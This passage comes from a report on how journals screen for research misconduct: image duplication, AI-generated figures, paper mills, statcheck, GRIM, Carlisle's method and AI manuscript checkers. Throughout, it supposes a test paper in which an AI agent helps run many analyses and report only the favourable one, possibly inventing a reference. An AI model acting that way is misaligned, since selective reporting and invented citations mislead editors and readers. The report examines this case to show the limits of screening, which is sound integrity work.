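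Resolving a concern before publication took an average of 1.5 hours of staff time, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. This compares an average with a maximum, so it exaggerates the typical saving. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reported averages for both stages at the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*. Each problem paper took 30 minutes before publication and six hours after it, which also supports the conclusion that resolving concerns before publication saves time.

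The 410 cases in ASM's pilot would have taken about 615 hours at 1.5 hours each, or less than four months of full-time work for one person, which a large publisher can manage. ASM has since moved the check to the revision stage, so that editors learn of problems before they accept a paper.

### Why 3.9% should be 9.4%

Chaturvedi and colleagues put the duplication rate at 3.9%. Because this is so close to the 3.8% from 2016, they conclude that duplication has not become more common, at least in their data. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by 6,416, although ASM had screened only 2,627:

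248 / 6,416 ≈ 3.9%

248 / 2,627 ≈ 9.4%

The larger number is probably the total number of manuscripts the society accepted that year, since it normally accepts about 6,300. Many of those would have had no photographs for Imagetwin to check. The 2016 study looked only at papers that mentioned western blots, so the fairer comparison with its 3.8% is 9.4%, which is about two and a half times as high.

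The pilot therefore does not support the claim that the rate has stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the rate has risen either, because the two studies measured different things. Imagetwin may find duplications that a person would miss. ASM counted control images that authors had reused without acknowledgement, while Bik and colleagues accepted controls reused within the same experiment. The 2016 study also covered published papers, some of which editors would already have corrected.

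ASM's software could also search other papers, but this explains little of the gap because only about 5% of the duplications involved a previously published article. Excluding those lowers the rate from 9.4% to about 8.9%.

The earlier trial at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* is a closer comparison because it also screened accepted manuscripts before publication. It found image concerns of any kind in 12 of 83 manuscripts (14.5%), compared with 410 of 2,627 (15.6%) in the later pilot. These figures are consistent with a stable rate, but 12 cases are too few to confirm it.

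### Most problem papers stay uncorrected

Finding a problematic image in a published paper often changes nothing. Aquarius and colleagues encountered this problem while reviewing animal studies of brain injury after subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet doctors had no effective treatment for patients. That made the researchers suspicious, so they dropped their original question and checked the studies' images.

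Of the 608 articles, 243 (40%) were problematic, nearly all because of their images. The team chose this field after seeing warning signs, so the figure is a poor estimate of the rate across biomedicine. Searching across papers was useful because 133 of the articles shared an image with a different article, and the 2016 search would have missed those overlaps.

The researchers posted their findings on PubPeer from August 2023 and also reported them to the journals or publishers. By the end of July 2025, this was the state of the 243 articles:

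| Action by the journal or publisher | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 55 | 22.6% |
| Retraction | 19 | 7.8% |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 2.9% |
| "Under investigation" notice | 5 | 2.1% |
| None of these | 157 | 64.6% |

Twelve of the corrections and retractions were unrelated to the team's reports. Nine of the 55 corrected articles still had image problems, either ones the correction had missed or new ones the team found.

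When the researchers made this count, about two thirds of the articles carried no warning to readers, although some reports were recent and a few journals had had little time to respond. Screening before publication avoids much of this delay because an editor can hold the manuscript until the authors answer.

### AI-generated images

An image generator can make a blot that has never appeared elsewhere, so duplicate detection has nothing to match. Detectors must instead look for statistical traces the generator left in the image. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*, Bik, who now uses both Imagetwin and Proofig, said she was very worried about AI's ability to produce convincing photographs and datasets.

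Free tools are poor at screening for manipulated images. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three on 48 western blots made with ChatGPT and 48 real ones. Is It AI? caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the real blots. Hive Moderation caught only 19% of the fakes. If one blot in 100 were fake, only about 2% of the flags from Is It AI? would be correct. Gosselin calls for detectors trained specifically on western blots.

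Specialised products appear to do much better. Proofig AI reports that its detector catches 97.7% of AI-generated blots and wrongly flags 0.002% of real ones, or about five in 250,000. For microscope images, the figures are 95.4% and 0.009%. A journal could use a detector with error rates that low on every submission. However, a detector may perform well on images from one generator and poorly on images from the next.

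Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, show that detection accuracy depends greatly on which generator made the image. They used 25 generators to produce 8,210 fake or partly fake academic images, after discarding the least convincing 29%, and tested detectors and general AI models on them. Average accuracy fell below 50% on images from 11 of the generators, and below 30% for four of those.

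People also did poorly, correctly classifying images as real, partly fake or wholly fake 44% of the time. GPT-4.1, the best general AI model on this task, reached 66%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but current generators may also make fakes that are harder to detect.

On the simpler question of whether an image was real or fake, the specialist detector with the highest accuracy, 79.5%, may have given almost every image the same answer. Zhang and colleagues also report macro-F1, a score that gives the real and fake groups equal weight however many images each contains, and this detector's macro-F1 was only 44.7%. If 80% of the images in a test belong to one group, a program that puts every image in that group will score 80% for accuracy and about 44% for macro-F1. Two other detectors were better, with accuracies of about 74% and macro-F1 scores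 of 65% and 67%.

AI generators also closely imitate the layout and labels of scientific charts and diagrams, which contain more text and structure than ordinary photographs. *SciFigDetect* (2026) presents a test collection of 150,807 AI-generated figures and 72,965 real ones, and shows that existing detectors are still far from reliable.

### What image screening would see in the test paper

Duplicate detection works because the evidence is in the paper itself. Two separate experiments will almost never produce the same pattern of specks and smudges, so a match needs an explanation. A screener can spot the match without knowing what the authors believed, and can then ask for the original data.

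Selective reporting leaves no such evidence, even in a paper full of photographs. Suppose a biologist photographs 20 areas of a tissue sample and publishes only the one that best fits her hypothesis. The software has nothing to flag, because the published picture is genuine and appears only once, and the other 19 are still on her computer.

Image screening is even less likely to catch the bias in the test paper on teenagers' sleep, which reports survey data and has no photographs. The paper might include a graph of hours of sleep against hours of screen use. Imagetwin could not detect problems in graphs during ASM's pilot, but even a program that could would miss the bias, because the graph would correctly plot real data from the specification the author chose.

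A detector for AI-generated figures might flag the graph if an image generator had drawn it, but the agent in the test paper would more likely have plotted it with ordinary code, as a human analyst would. Even if the flag were correct, the editor would learn only how the author had made the figure. The other 99 specifications were never plotted, so screening would miss them and the paper would pass.

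## Screening for paper mills

Screening for paper mills means checking a manuscript for signs that it came from a business that produces papers in bulk. Some signs are in the text, and others are in records that readers never see, such as the email address used to submit the manuscript and the reviewers' names.

### How fake papers got into Hindawi's journals

The best-known case involves Hindawi, an open-access publisher with about 250 journals, which the US publisher Wiley bought in 2021. Hindawi charged authors a fee for each published article and ran many special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme. An outside guest editor recruits authors for a special issue and has some independence in choosing what to accept.

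The guest editors' independence was the weak point. In *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security*, Flynn (2023), Wiley's head of research publishing, explained that people had used made-up credentials to pose as scholars and become guest editors. Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on its manuscripts, but they offered little protection when the person making the decisions was dishonest.

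Elisabeth Bik was less willing to treat the editors as impostors. In Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi’s mass retraction of “Special Issues” papers* (2023), she suggested that they were either "asleep at the wheel" or knowingly ignoring the problem. One professor edited two special issues through a former student's email account. The nearly 300 articles in them were mostly gibberish, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* (2023).

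Hindawi began its main investigation in April 2022, after the chief editor of one journal raised concerns about papers in a special issue. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reports that the integrity team found reviews with identical text, a few people who had reviewed a great many papers, and some reviewers who had responded extremely quickly. The team searched for the same people in other journals and found networks of reviewers and editors who appeared to be working together.

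*The Hindawi Files. Part 2* argues that public reports of obvious paper-mill activity appeared before either Hindawi or Wiley noticed it. Nick Wise, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, investigated one Hindawi journal whose output had grown about tenfold. He told Times Higher Education that publishers should treat such growth as a warning (*Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*, 2022).

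Hindawi announced its first 511 retractions in September 2022. It chose those papers based on reviewer activity alone, without having to show that any particular dataset was fake. By December 2023, it had retracted more than 8,000 articles that year. Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023) reports that this was more than all publishers combined had ever retracted in a single year. Hindawi's two-year total had passed 11,300 by May 2024, according to UKSG (2024), an association of librarians and publishers.

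Wiley paused the special issues and lost $9 million in revenue in one quarter. It later told investors to expect a loss of $35–40 million for the financial year and said it would drop the Hindawi name. It also closed 19 former Hindawi journals, although a spokesperson attributed the closures to other factors, such as low submission rates.

### What screeners look for

A mill keeps its costs down by reusing text, email accounts, references and reviewers. Most of the signals come from that reuse.

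**Odd paraphrases.** A mill may copy a published passage and run it through paraphrasing or translation software so that a plagiarism checker will not flag it. Simple software replaces words one at a time, even in fixed technical terms, so "breast cancer" might become "bosom peril". Sleuths call these "tortured phrases". The Problematic Paper Screener, a public tool, finds and lists papers that contain them. No specialist would write such a phrase by accident, so even one is a good reason to investigate further.

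**Duplicate submissions.** Journals expect authors to submit a manuscript to one journal at a time. A mill that has promised a customer a publication can save months by sending the paper to several journals at once. A single journal can't detect this, so publishers have to compare their submissions. Some matches are innocent, as when an author gives up on a journal that has asked for revisions and submits elsewhere while the first journal still considers the paper active.

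**Irrelevant references.** Some mills also sell citations, which they can add to any manuscript they produce. The same unrelated references then appear in papers on quite different subjects.

Mills often handle the correspondence themselves, so they need email accounts they control. Wise found that ten papers in one Hindawi special issue had arrived on the same day from nearly identical addresses at a university that none of the authors attended.

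**Reviewers and editors.** A mill that controls a reviewer or an editor can get many papers accepted, but the same name then recurs across those papers. Publishers are best placed to see this because most journals keep reviewers' names confidential.

### Editors and brokers

A few journals name the editor who handled each article, which allows outsiders to look for networks. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) analysed 276,956 articles in *PLOS ONE*. For each of 18,329 editors, they counted the accepted papers that the journal later retracted and compared this count with the number expected by chance, given the retraction rate in each year. They did the same for papers with comments on PubPeer.

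The researchers flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total. These editors had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. Some concentration was inevitable, because the researchers had selected most of them for having too many retracted or criticised papers. But more than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted. Members of one group, spread over four countries, sent most of their submissions to one another.

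Richardson and colleagues also used PubPeer reports to link papers that shared an image. Their network contained 2,213 articles, and connected papers tended to come from the same publisher and the same few years. This pattern is consistent with a business making papers in batches from a stock of images and placing each batch with a cooperative journal. Only 34% of the articles had been retracted.

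Some businesses sell access to journals. One of them, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), publishes a list of journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the index Scopus dropped several of these journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them from its list and added new ones. Papers in the listed journals were often far off topic. For example, a journal on HIV/AIDS care published a paper about roasting hazelnuts.

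Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles has doubled every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature has doubled every 15 years. They acknowledge that part of the trend could come from people looking harder for such articles, since they can count only the ones that somebody has noticed.

### The publishers' shared hub

Because mills move between publishers, STM launched the Integrity Hub in 2022 to let publishers share information. In *The STM Integrity Hub*, van Rossum, the project's director, describes three functions. The Hub compares manuscripts under review at different publishers to find duplicate submissions. It maintains a shared list of fake email addresses and web domains. It also passes manuscripts to outside tools, such as the Papermill Alarm from the company Clear Skies.

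In 2024 the Hub was screening about 20,000 manuscripts a month, and more than 1% were duplicate submissions. By September 2025, more than 35 publishers were using it to screen 125,000 papers a month with 15 tools, according to STM (2025). They were intercepting about 1,000 submissions a month on suspicion of paper-mill activity.

That is 0.8% of the papers screened. Richardson and colleagues cite publishers who believe that up to one in seven of their submissions probably come from mills, which would be nearly 18,000 of the Hub's 125,000 papers. Possible reasons for the gap are that mills target some journals much more than others and that publishers flag many papers but intercept only the clearest cases.

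STM does not report how many of the suspected fakes intercepted by the Hub proved to be fake, and it does not estimate how many mill papers the Hub missed. Without those two numbers, nobody can work out the Hub's sensitivity or the share of its interceptions that were mistakes.

In March 2026 Elsevier announced that it had extended its Check Integrity tool to nearly 2,000 journals. The tool flags possible problems, such as unauthorised changes to the author list and editors' conflicts of interest, for specialist analysts to assess. *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026) reports that "a significant number" of potential issues led to corrective action, but gives neither the number nor an error rate.

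These teams have more to check every year. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals on the ScholarOne submission system received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the previous year. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, notes that this could reflect either ordinary growth or low-effort AI-assisted papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them. Caution is also needed because some journals fall into the smallest group after an unusually slow quarter, and their numbers would tend to recover anyway.

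### A classifier for cancer papers

One screening tool has published error rates. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise paper-mill articles from their titles and abstracts alone. They suspected that mills write from templates, changing the name of the gene or the cancer but keeping the surrounding sentences.

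The researchers matched 2,202 cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database lists as retracted paper-mill products with 2,202 presumed genuine ones. They used most of these to train BERT, a fairly small language model that can learn to sort text into categories. The model estimates the probability that each sentence in a paper's title and abstract comes from a mill paper. It flags the paper if the average probability is above a threshold, which the researchers chose mainly to limit false alarms.

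They tested the model on papers that were not in its training data. Some came from the same database, and others came from lists that sleuths had compiled after finding manipulated images.

| Source of the mill papers | Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Genuine papers not flagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch database | 239 of 276 (87%) | 263 of 275 (96%) |
| Sleuths' lists | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |

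Scancar and colleagues then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. The share passed 10% in 2022 even among the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal.

How many of the flags are wrong depends heavily on the specificity. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% would be wrong if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. That estimate uses the lower specificity, 96%. But with those figures the model should have flagged about 12% of all papers, more than it did. It is possible to work backwards from the actual result instead:

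share flagged = (mill share × sensitivity) + (genuine share × false-alarm rate)

| Specificity | Implied share of mill papers | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 7% | 38% |
| 99% | 10% | 9% |

The number of wrongly flagged papers would therefore be between 24,000 and 98,000. The results for older papers suggest it is closer to the lower figure. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers, it should have flagged nearly 4% of papers from the early 2000s even if none came from a mill, but it flagged only about 1%.

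More recent papers are harder to judge because the genuine papers in the tests were not typical. Of the original 2,202 genuine papers, about a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, all in the same four journals. The model later flagged 36% of all cancer papers from China, so it is important to know whether it can tell mill papers from ordinary Chinese ones.

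Scancar and colleagues considered whether the model had simply learned to recognise Chinese authors' English. They were somewhat reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. However, half of the test papers were genuine, and probably few of those came from China. If so, around nine in ten of the mill papers came from China, and about 90% of the misses would too, whether or not the model was biased. Testing the model on Chinese papers verified as genuine would be much more informative.

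### Retracted papers may not represent the rest

The model learned from papers that publishers had caught, which may differ from the ones they missed. Richardson and colleagues collected suspected mill papers and found that publishers had retracted only 29% of them. They estimate that only about 25% of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted.

Retractions also tend to come in batches, after a publisher investigates a particular journal or network. Wiley, through Hindawi, was the most common publisher in the training data. A mill that used different templates and never sold to a journal under investigation would contribute nothing to the training.

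The "paper mill" label is also uncertain, because Retraction Watch staff assign it from their reading of the publisher's notice, and publishers investigate in different ways. Hindawi, for example, retracted its first batch of papers for manipulated peer review, and the listed authors may have written some of those papers themselves.

The test on the sleuths' lists partly addresses this concern, because sleuths had found those papers through their images and the model flagged the same 87% from the text. Scancar and colleagues also tried the model on 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found misidentified cell lines or incorrect genetic sequences, and it flagged 72%. The lower figure may not mean that the model missed more mill papers, because genuine laboratories also make these mistakes.

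All three groups consist of papers that somebody had already found suspicious. The model's sensitivity to mill papers that nobody has suspected is unknown and could be much lower than 87%.

Three journals from one large publisher are now trying the model on new submissions. Editors do not reject a paper on the model's result alone. They also do not tell authors that a paper was flagged, so that mills cannot adjust their templates in response.

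### Fluent AI text removes some of the signals

A language model can rewrite a copied passage without producing tortured phrases, because it leaves standard terms such as "breast cancer" unchanged. It can also write abstracts on a thousand different genes without repeating a sentence. A screener who relies on odd wording or repeated templates will therefore find less to flag, even if mills are producing more papers.

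The number of cancer papers that the BERT model flagged peaked in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that mills may have used AI to move to new templates. They also suggest that publishers' countermeasures may be working, or that PubMed, the database they used, may not yet have listed all the recent papers.

A paper mill's business practices leave signals even when its prose improves. The mill still has to place papers for many customers, often through the same reviewers and editors. If it sells citations, they have to appear in someone's reference list. Two journals can still discover that they are reviewing the same manuscript, unless the mill has reworded it for each of them.

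Mills can hide these connections, but this takes more work than improving the English because they need separate email accounts, a wider range of reviewers and believable identities. Some already manage this. Flynn reports cases in which people had taken over real researchers' credentials, which makes a false reviewer much harder to spot.

Researchers can also use AI to produce a weak paper without a mill. Dahl points out that hiring a mill means finding a seller, paying and knowingly doing something wrong, whereas a researcher who drafts a paper with AI can easily feel that the work is still her own. A researcher working alone this way has no accomplices for network analysis to find.

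### What paper-mill screening would see in the test paper

The test paper on teenagers' sleep comes from a real researcher who did not buy it. She submits it to one journal from her university address, and the reviewers and editor have no connection to her. The duplicate-submission check, the shared list of fake addresses and the search for reviewer networks would all correctly show no problem.

The text would probably pass as well. It is original, and an AI agent that helped write it would have used the normal technical terms. The agent might have invented a reference, which a citation checker could catch. The author would then replace the reference and resubmit the paper with the same specification and result.

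A screening tool could also flag the paper for resembling the formulaic articles that mills produce from public health surveys. An integrity analyst would then ask who wrote the paper and where the data came from. The author could answer both questions truthfully, and the analyst would have good grounds to clear her.

The BERT model is designed for cancer research, but a similar model trained on survey studies would also be unable to detect that a researcher had run several specifications and reported only one. It would read only the title and abstract, which describe the reported specification and would be the same if she had run no others. The model would therefore give the paper the same score either way.

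## Checking the statistics inside a single paper

Simple arithmetic can often show that a reported number is impossible, and it needs only the published paper. Language models can now read a whole manuscript and comment on whether the method is valid. It is much harder to tell from the paper alone whether the authors chose the reported analysis from several and left out the others.

### Recomputing p-values

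Psychology papers usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as t(28) = 2.20, p = .04. The 2.20 is the test statistic, which compares the size of the effect with the uncertainty around it. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it and see whether it matches the one reported.

Statcheck is a free program that automatically checks the p-values reported in a paper. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. The program converts the paper to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. It classes a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on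 opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold.

Suppose a paper reports F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001. The recomputed p-value is about 0.31, so statcheck flags a gross inconsistency, but it can't determine which number is wrong. The F-value may have a misplaced decimal point and should be 12.03, in which case the reported p-value is correct.

Statcheck also allows for rounding. For t(28) = 2.0, the recomputed p-value is .055, which seems to contradict a reported "p < .05". However, the unrounded t-value could be just under 2.05, which would give a p-value just below .05, so statcheck does not flag the result.

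Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It found readable test results in 16,695 of them. Of those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross inconsistency. Of the 258,105 individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest that some authors may round p-values down on purpose, that journals may favour papers with accidentally significant results, or that researchers may not double-check results they hoped for. Failing to double-check is a mild form of confirmatory bias, and statcheck can catch it because it leaves a wrong number in the paper. An AI agent that copies results into a manuscript by script should make fewer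 of these errors, so statcheck would find less.

### Journals that adopted statcheck

Several journals now run statcheck during peer review, according to Nature's *'Spell-Checker for Statistics' Reduces Errors in the Psychology Literature*. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* provides the best evidence on whether this helps. It compared two journals that adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not, using more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics from before and after the change.

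Inconsistencies and errors that changed whether a result was significant both fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but they did not assign the journals at random, and a journal that adopts statcheck may tighten its other standards at the same time. It is still plausible that statcheck caused the steeper drop, because an author who learns of a mismatch before publication can easily fix it.

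### The dispute over false alarms

In 2016 a researcher in Tilburg posted statcheck reports to PubPeer for large numbers of published papers. Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist whose papers were among them, objected. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he counted five real mistakes and 30 false alarms in the program's results for two of his papers.

Most of the false alarms occurred because Schmidt had corrected his p-values for a violated statistical assumption but reported the original degrees of freedom, as was customary. The correction made the p-values larger, and Statcheck recomputed them without it, so its results did not match his.

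The same thing can happen to an author who is open about running many tests. Say she reports t(3000) = 2.90, which has a p-value of .0037. If she ran 20 tests and corrects for this by multiplying the p-value by 20, she gets about .075, which Statcheck would flag as a gross inconsistency. If she hid the other 19 tests and reported .0037, her paper would pass.

The German Psychological Society demanded that all incorrect PubPeer entries be deleted. The person who wrote the reports replied in Retraction Watch's *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that he was rescanning the papers with an improved version of the program. Schmidt wrote in May 2017 that even demonstrably wrong entries remained uncorrected.

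The two sides also disagreed about statcheck's accuracy. The developers' study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), put its sensitivity between 85.3% and 100% and its specificity between 96% and 100%, depending on the settings. Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of only 52% from the same data. Among 1,120 test results, he counted 29 errors that statcheck caught, about 27 that it missed and 19 false alarms.

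The estimates seem to disagree because Schmidt's estimate of 27 misses appears to include errors among the 435 results that statcheck could not read. If only five of the misses were in results it could read, statcheck caught 29 of the 34 errors in those results. That is a sensitivity of 85.3%, which matches the developers' lowest figure. Schmidt's figure is more useful for an editor who wants to know how many of a paper's errors statcheck will find.

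Schmidt's counts also mean that, because errors were rare, about 40% of the flags (19 of 48) were wrong despite the high specificity. The developers acknowledged that corrections like Schmidt's were more common than they had thought, but found that these did not explain the high error rates in psychology.

Statcheck still misses many results. According to its website, it detects about 60% of the tests in typical psychology journals and usually can't read tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, showed that small departures from APA format, such as a semicolon in place of a comma or an effect size before the p-value, are enough to make the program miss a result. Böschen concludes that nobody should use it to check for errors. That goes too far for journals that enforce APA format, but a clean report on a paper from any other journal may only mean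 that statcheck detected no tests.

### Impossible averages

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced, checks averages of whole numbers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 28 people rate their sleep on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper gives the average as 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the only possible averages near that value are:

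96 / 28 ≈ 3.43

97 / 28 ≈ 3.46

If a paper reports an average of 3.45 for 28 whole-number ratings, something in it is wrong, because no set of 28 whole numbers has that average. A related test, GRIMMER, checks whether a reported standard deviation is possible.

*The GRIM Test* applied the method to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 had averages that the test could check. Of those, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible average, and 16 contained several. *Statistical heartburn* describes how critics also used GRIM and GRIMMER to check four papers from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab.

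An impossible average does not prove fraud, because it may come from a typing error or from leaving out someone who skipped the question. The critic may also have misunderstood the scale. If each of the 28 people answered two questions and the paper averaged all 56 answers, then 3.45 is possible, because 193 / 56 ≈ 3.45.

That mistake has caused at least one public dispute. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a critic who found averages that seemed impossible in studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. The critic had assumed one rating per participant, but the researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. Ages can cause a similar problem if researchers calculated them from dates of birth instead of recording whole years.

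GRIM also loses power in larger samples. With 28 people, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so a made-up average has about a 72% chance of failing the test. With 100 people or more, practically every two-decimal average is possible, so GRIM can't detect anything.

GRIM is hard to automate because the average, the sample size and the type of scale often appear in different parts of a paper. A person usually has to gather them, so GRIM is better suited to investigating a suspicious paper than to screening thousands.

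### Trial groups that are too alike or too different

Carlisle's method, named after the British anaesthetist John Carlisle, applies to randomised trials. Chance alone determines which participants receive the treatment, so any difference between the groups at the start, such as in age or weight, should be due to chance. The p-values for these baseline differences should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

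Suppose a trial reports six unrelated characteristics and all six p-values are above 0.8, which means that the groups are very similar on every one. The probability of this is:

0.2^6 = 0.000064, or about 1 in 16,000

People who invent data often make the groups too similar, which produces many p-values close to one, so this pattern is a reason to ask for the original records. Many p-values close to zero mean the groups are too different. The randomisation may have failed, or the authors may have labelled standard errors as standard deviations, which makes the participants look less varied than they were and the gap between groups look larger.

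The calculation multiplies probabilities as if the characteristics were unrelated. This exaggerates how surprising the result is when they are related, as height and weight are. Screening many trials can also flag honest ones, because about one in 10,000 honest trials will have a one-in-10,000 result by chance.

The best-known error found with this method was in PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Carlisle flagged the trial in 2017 in a survey of more than 5,000 trials. The trial's investigators then found that staff had not randomised some participants individually. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the 2013 paper and published a new analysis in 2018.

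People who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials, can use checklists to decide which trials to trust. One of these, INSPECT-SR, includes checks on retraction notices, ethics approval, trial registration, copied text and implausible results. A checklist can combine several weak warning signs, but a person has to work through it for each trial.

These checks are not designed to find selective reporting. Researchers record baseline characteristics before treatment starts, so a team that measures 20 outcomes and publishes one will have ordinary baseline data. *Tools of the data detective*, Crone and Green's (2025) review of statistical tools for psychology, similarly distinguishes fabricated data, which the tools are meant to detect, from p-hacking, which exploits flexibility in the analysis.

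One of their cases shows that the line can be hard to draw. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, noticed that the results of a study by the social psychologist Dirk Smeesters matched its hypotheses too closely, and his simulations showed that ordinary sampling was very unlikely to produce such data. Smeesters admitted leaving out data to reach significance. The university's committee needed his data files to establish whether he had also fabricated data, but he said they had been lost with a home computer.

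### Language models that read whole manuscripts

Statcheck and GRIM each check for one kind of error. A language model can check the whole manuscript for many kinds, including faulty derivations, unsuitable methods and conclusions that the tables contradict. Tests of these checkers usually report recall (also called sensitivity) and precision, the share of flags that are correct.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published papers about AI. One copy of the model looked for mistakes, and a second reviewed each one to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. One paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

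To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on incorrect references to equations, tables and figures (53.8%).

A precision of 83% is good for a tool that checks anything an author might write. But the checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so an editor could not decide which papers need attention by whether they were flagged. Sorting the mistakes by importance helps. The checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could affect the results or mislead readers. The human reviewers marked 86, including 62 of the checker's 76.

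Bianchi and colleagues limited the checker to objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula, and told it not to comment on choices of experimental design.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested a wider range of errors. He planted 100 in ten psychology papers, including problems with measurement, causal claims and generalisation. The first set proved too easy, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important text. For example, he removed a necessary statistical transformation from one paper and the explanation of how the authors had calculated their main outcome from another. He then tried several general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. These are some of the results:

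| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

The systems often caught different errors. Together they found 93, and the general-purpose models alone found 91, so a journal could get most of the benefit by running several cheap models. Litvak ran the tests between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better. He also cites a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas.

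Recall doesn't measure how many comments a journal would have to review. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, of which roughly seven matched planted errors. Some of the others may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not check, so the precision is unknown. He also used a language model for most of the matching between comments and planted errors, and checked only some of the results by hand.

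Planted errors may also differ from real ones. Litvak spread his evenly across categories, but real papers may contain many more of the errors that the models tend to miss.

### Missing information

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the information about preregistration, which is a dated public record of the hypotheses and analysis plan made before the results are known. He had also deleted the paper's statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out p-hacking. A careful human reviewer might have asked about unreported measures.

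This is the closest these tests come to the problem of AI-amplified confirmatory bias. It covers only one paper and one set of deletions, so it can't show how often models would miss such a gap. It would also be easy to tell a model to look for the statement every time. But an author can simply state that she reported everything, and a model with only the manuscript can't tell whether that is true.

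Journals are beginning to use these checkers anyway. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership with Refine.ink to add its assessments to the submission process. In his test, Refine.ink was among the best systems at finding statistical errors and study design problems, but among the weakest at noticing incomplete reporting. The economics journals may therefore catch more mistakes in the analyses they receive but learn little more about analyses left out of the paper.

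### Sound numbers and a defensible method

The test paper reports one specification from a public survey of several thousand teenagers. Its estimate and p-value come from a regression table, which statcheck probably could not read. If the author also gave the result in APA format, statcheck's recomputed p-value would match the reported one, because the agent's arithmetic was correct. GRIM has no power with a sample this large, and Carlisle's method does not apply because screen time was not randomised.

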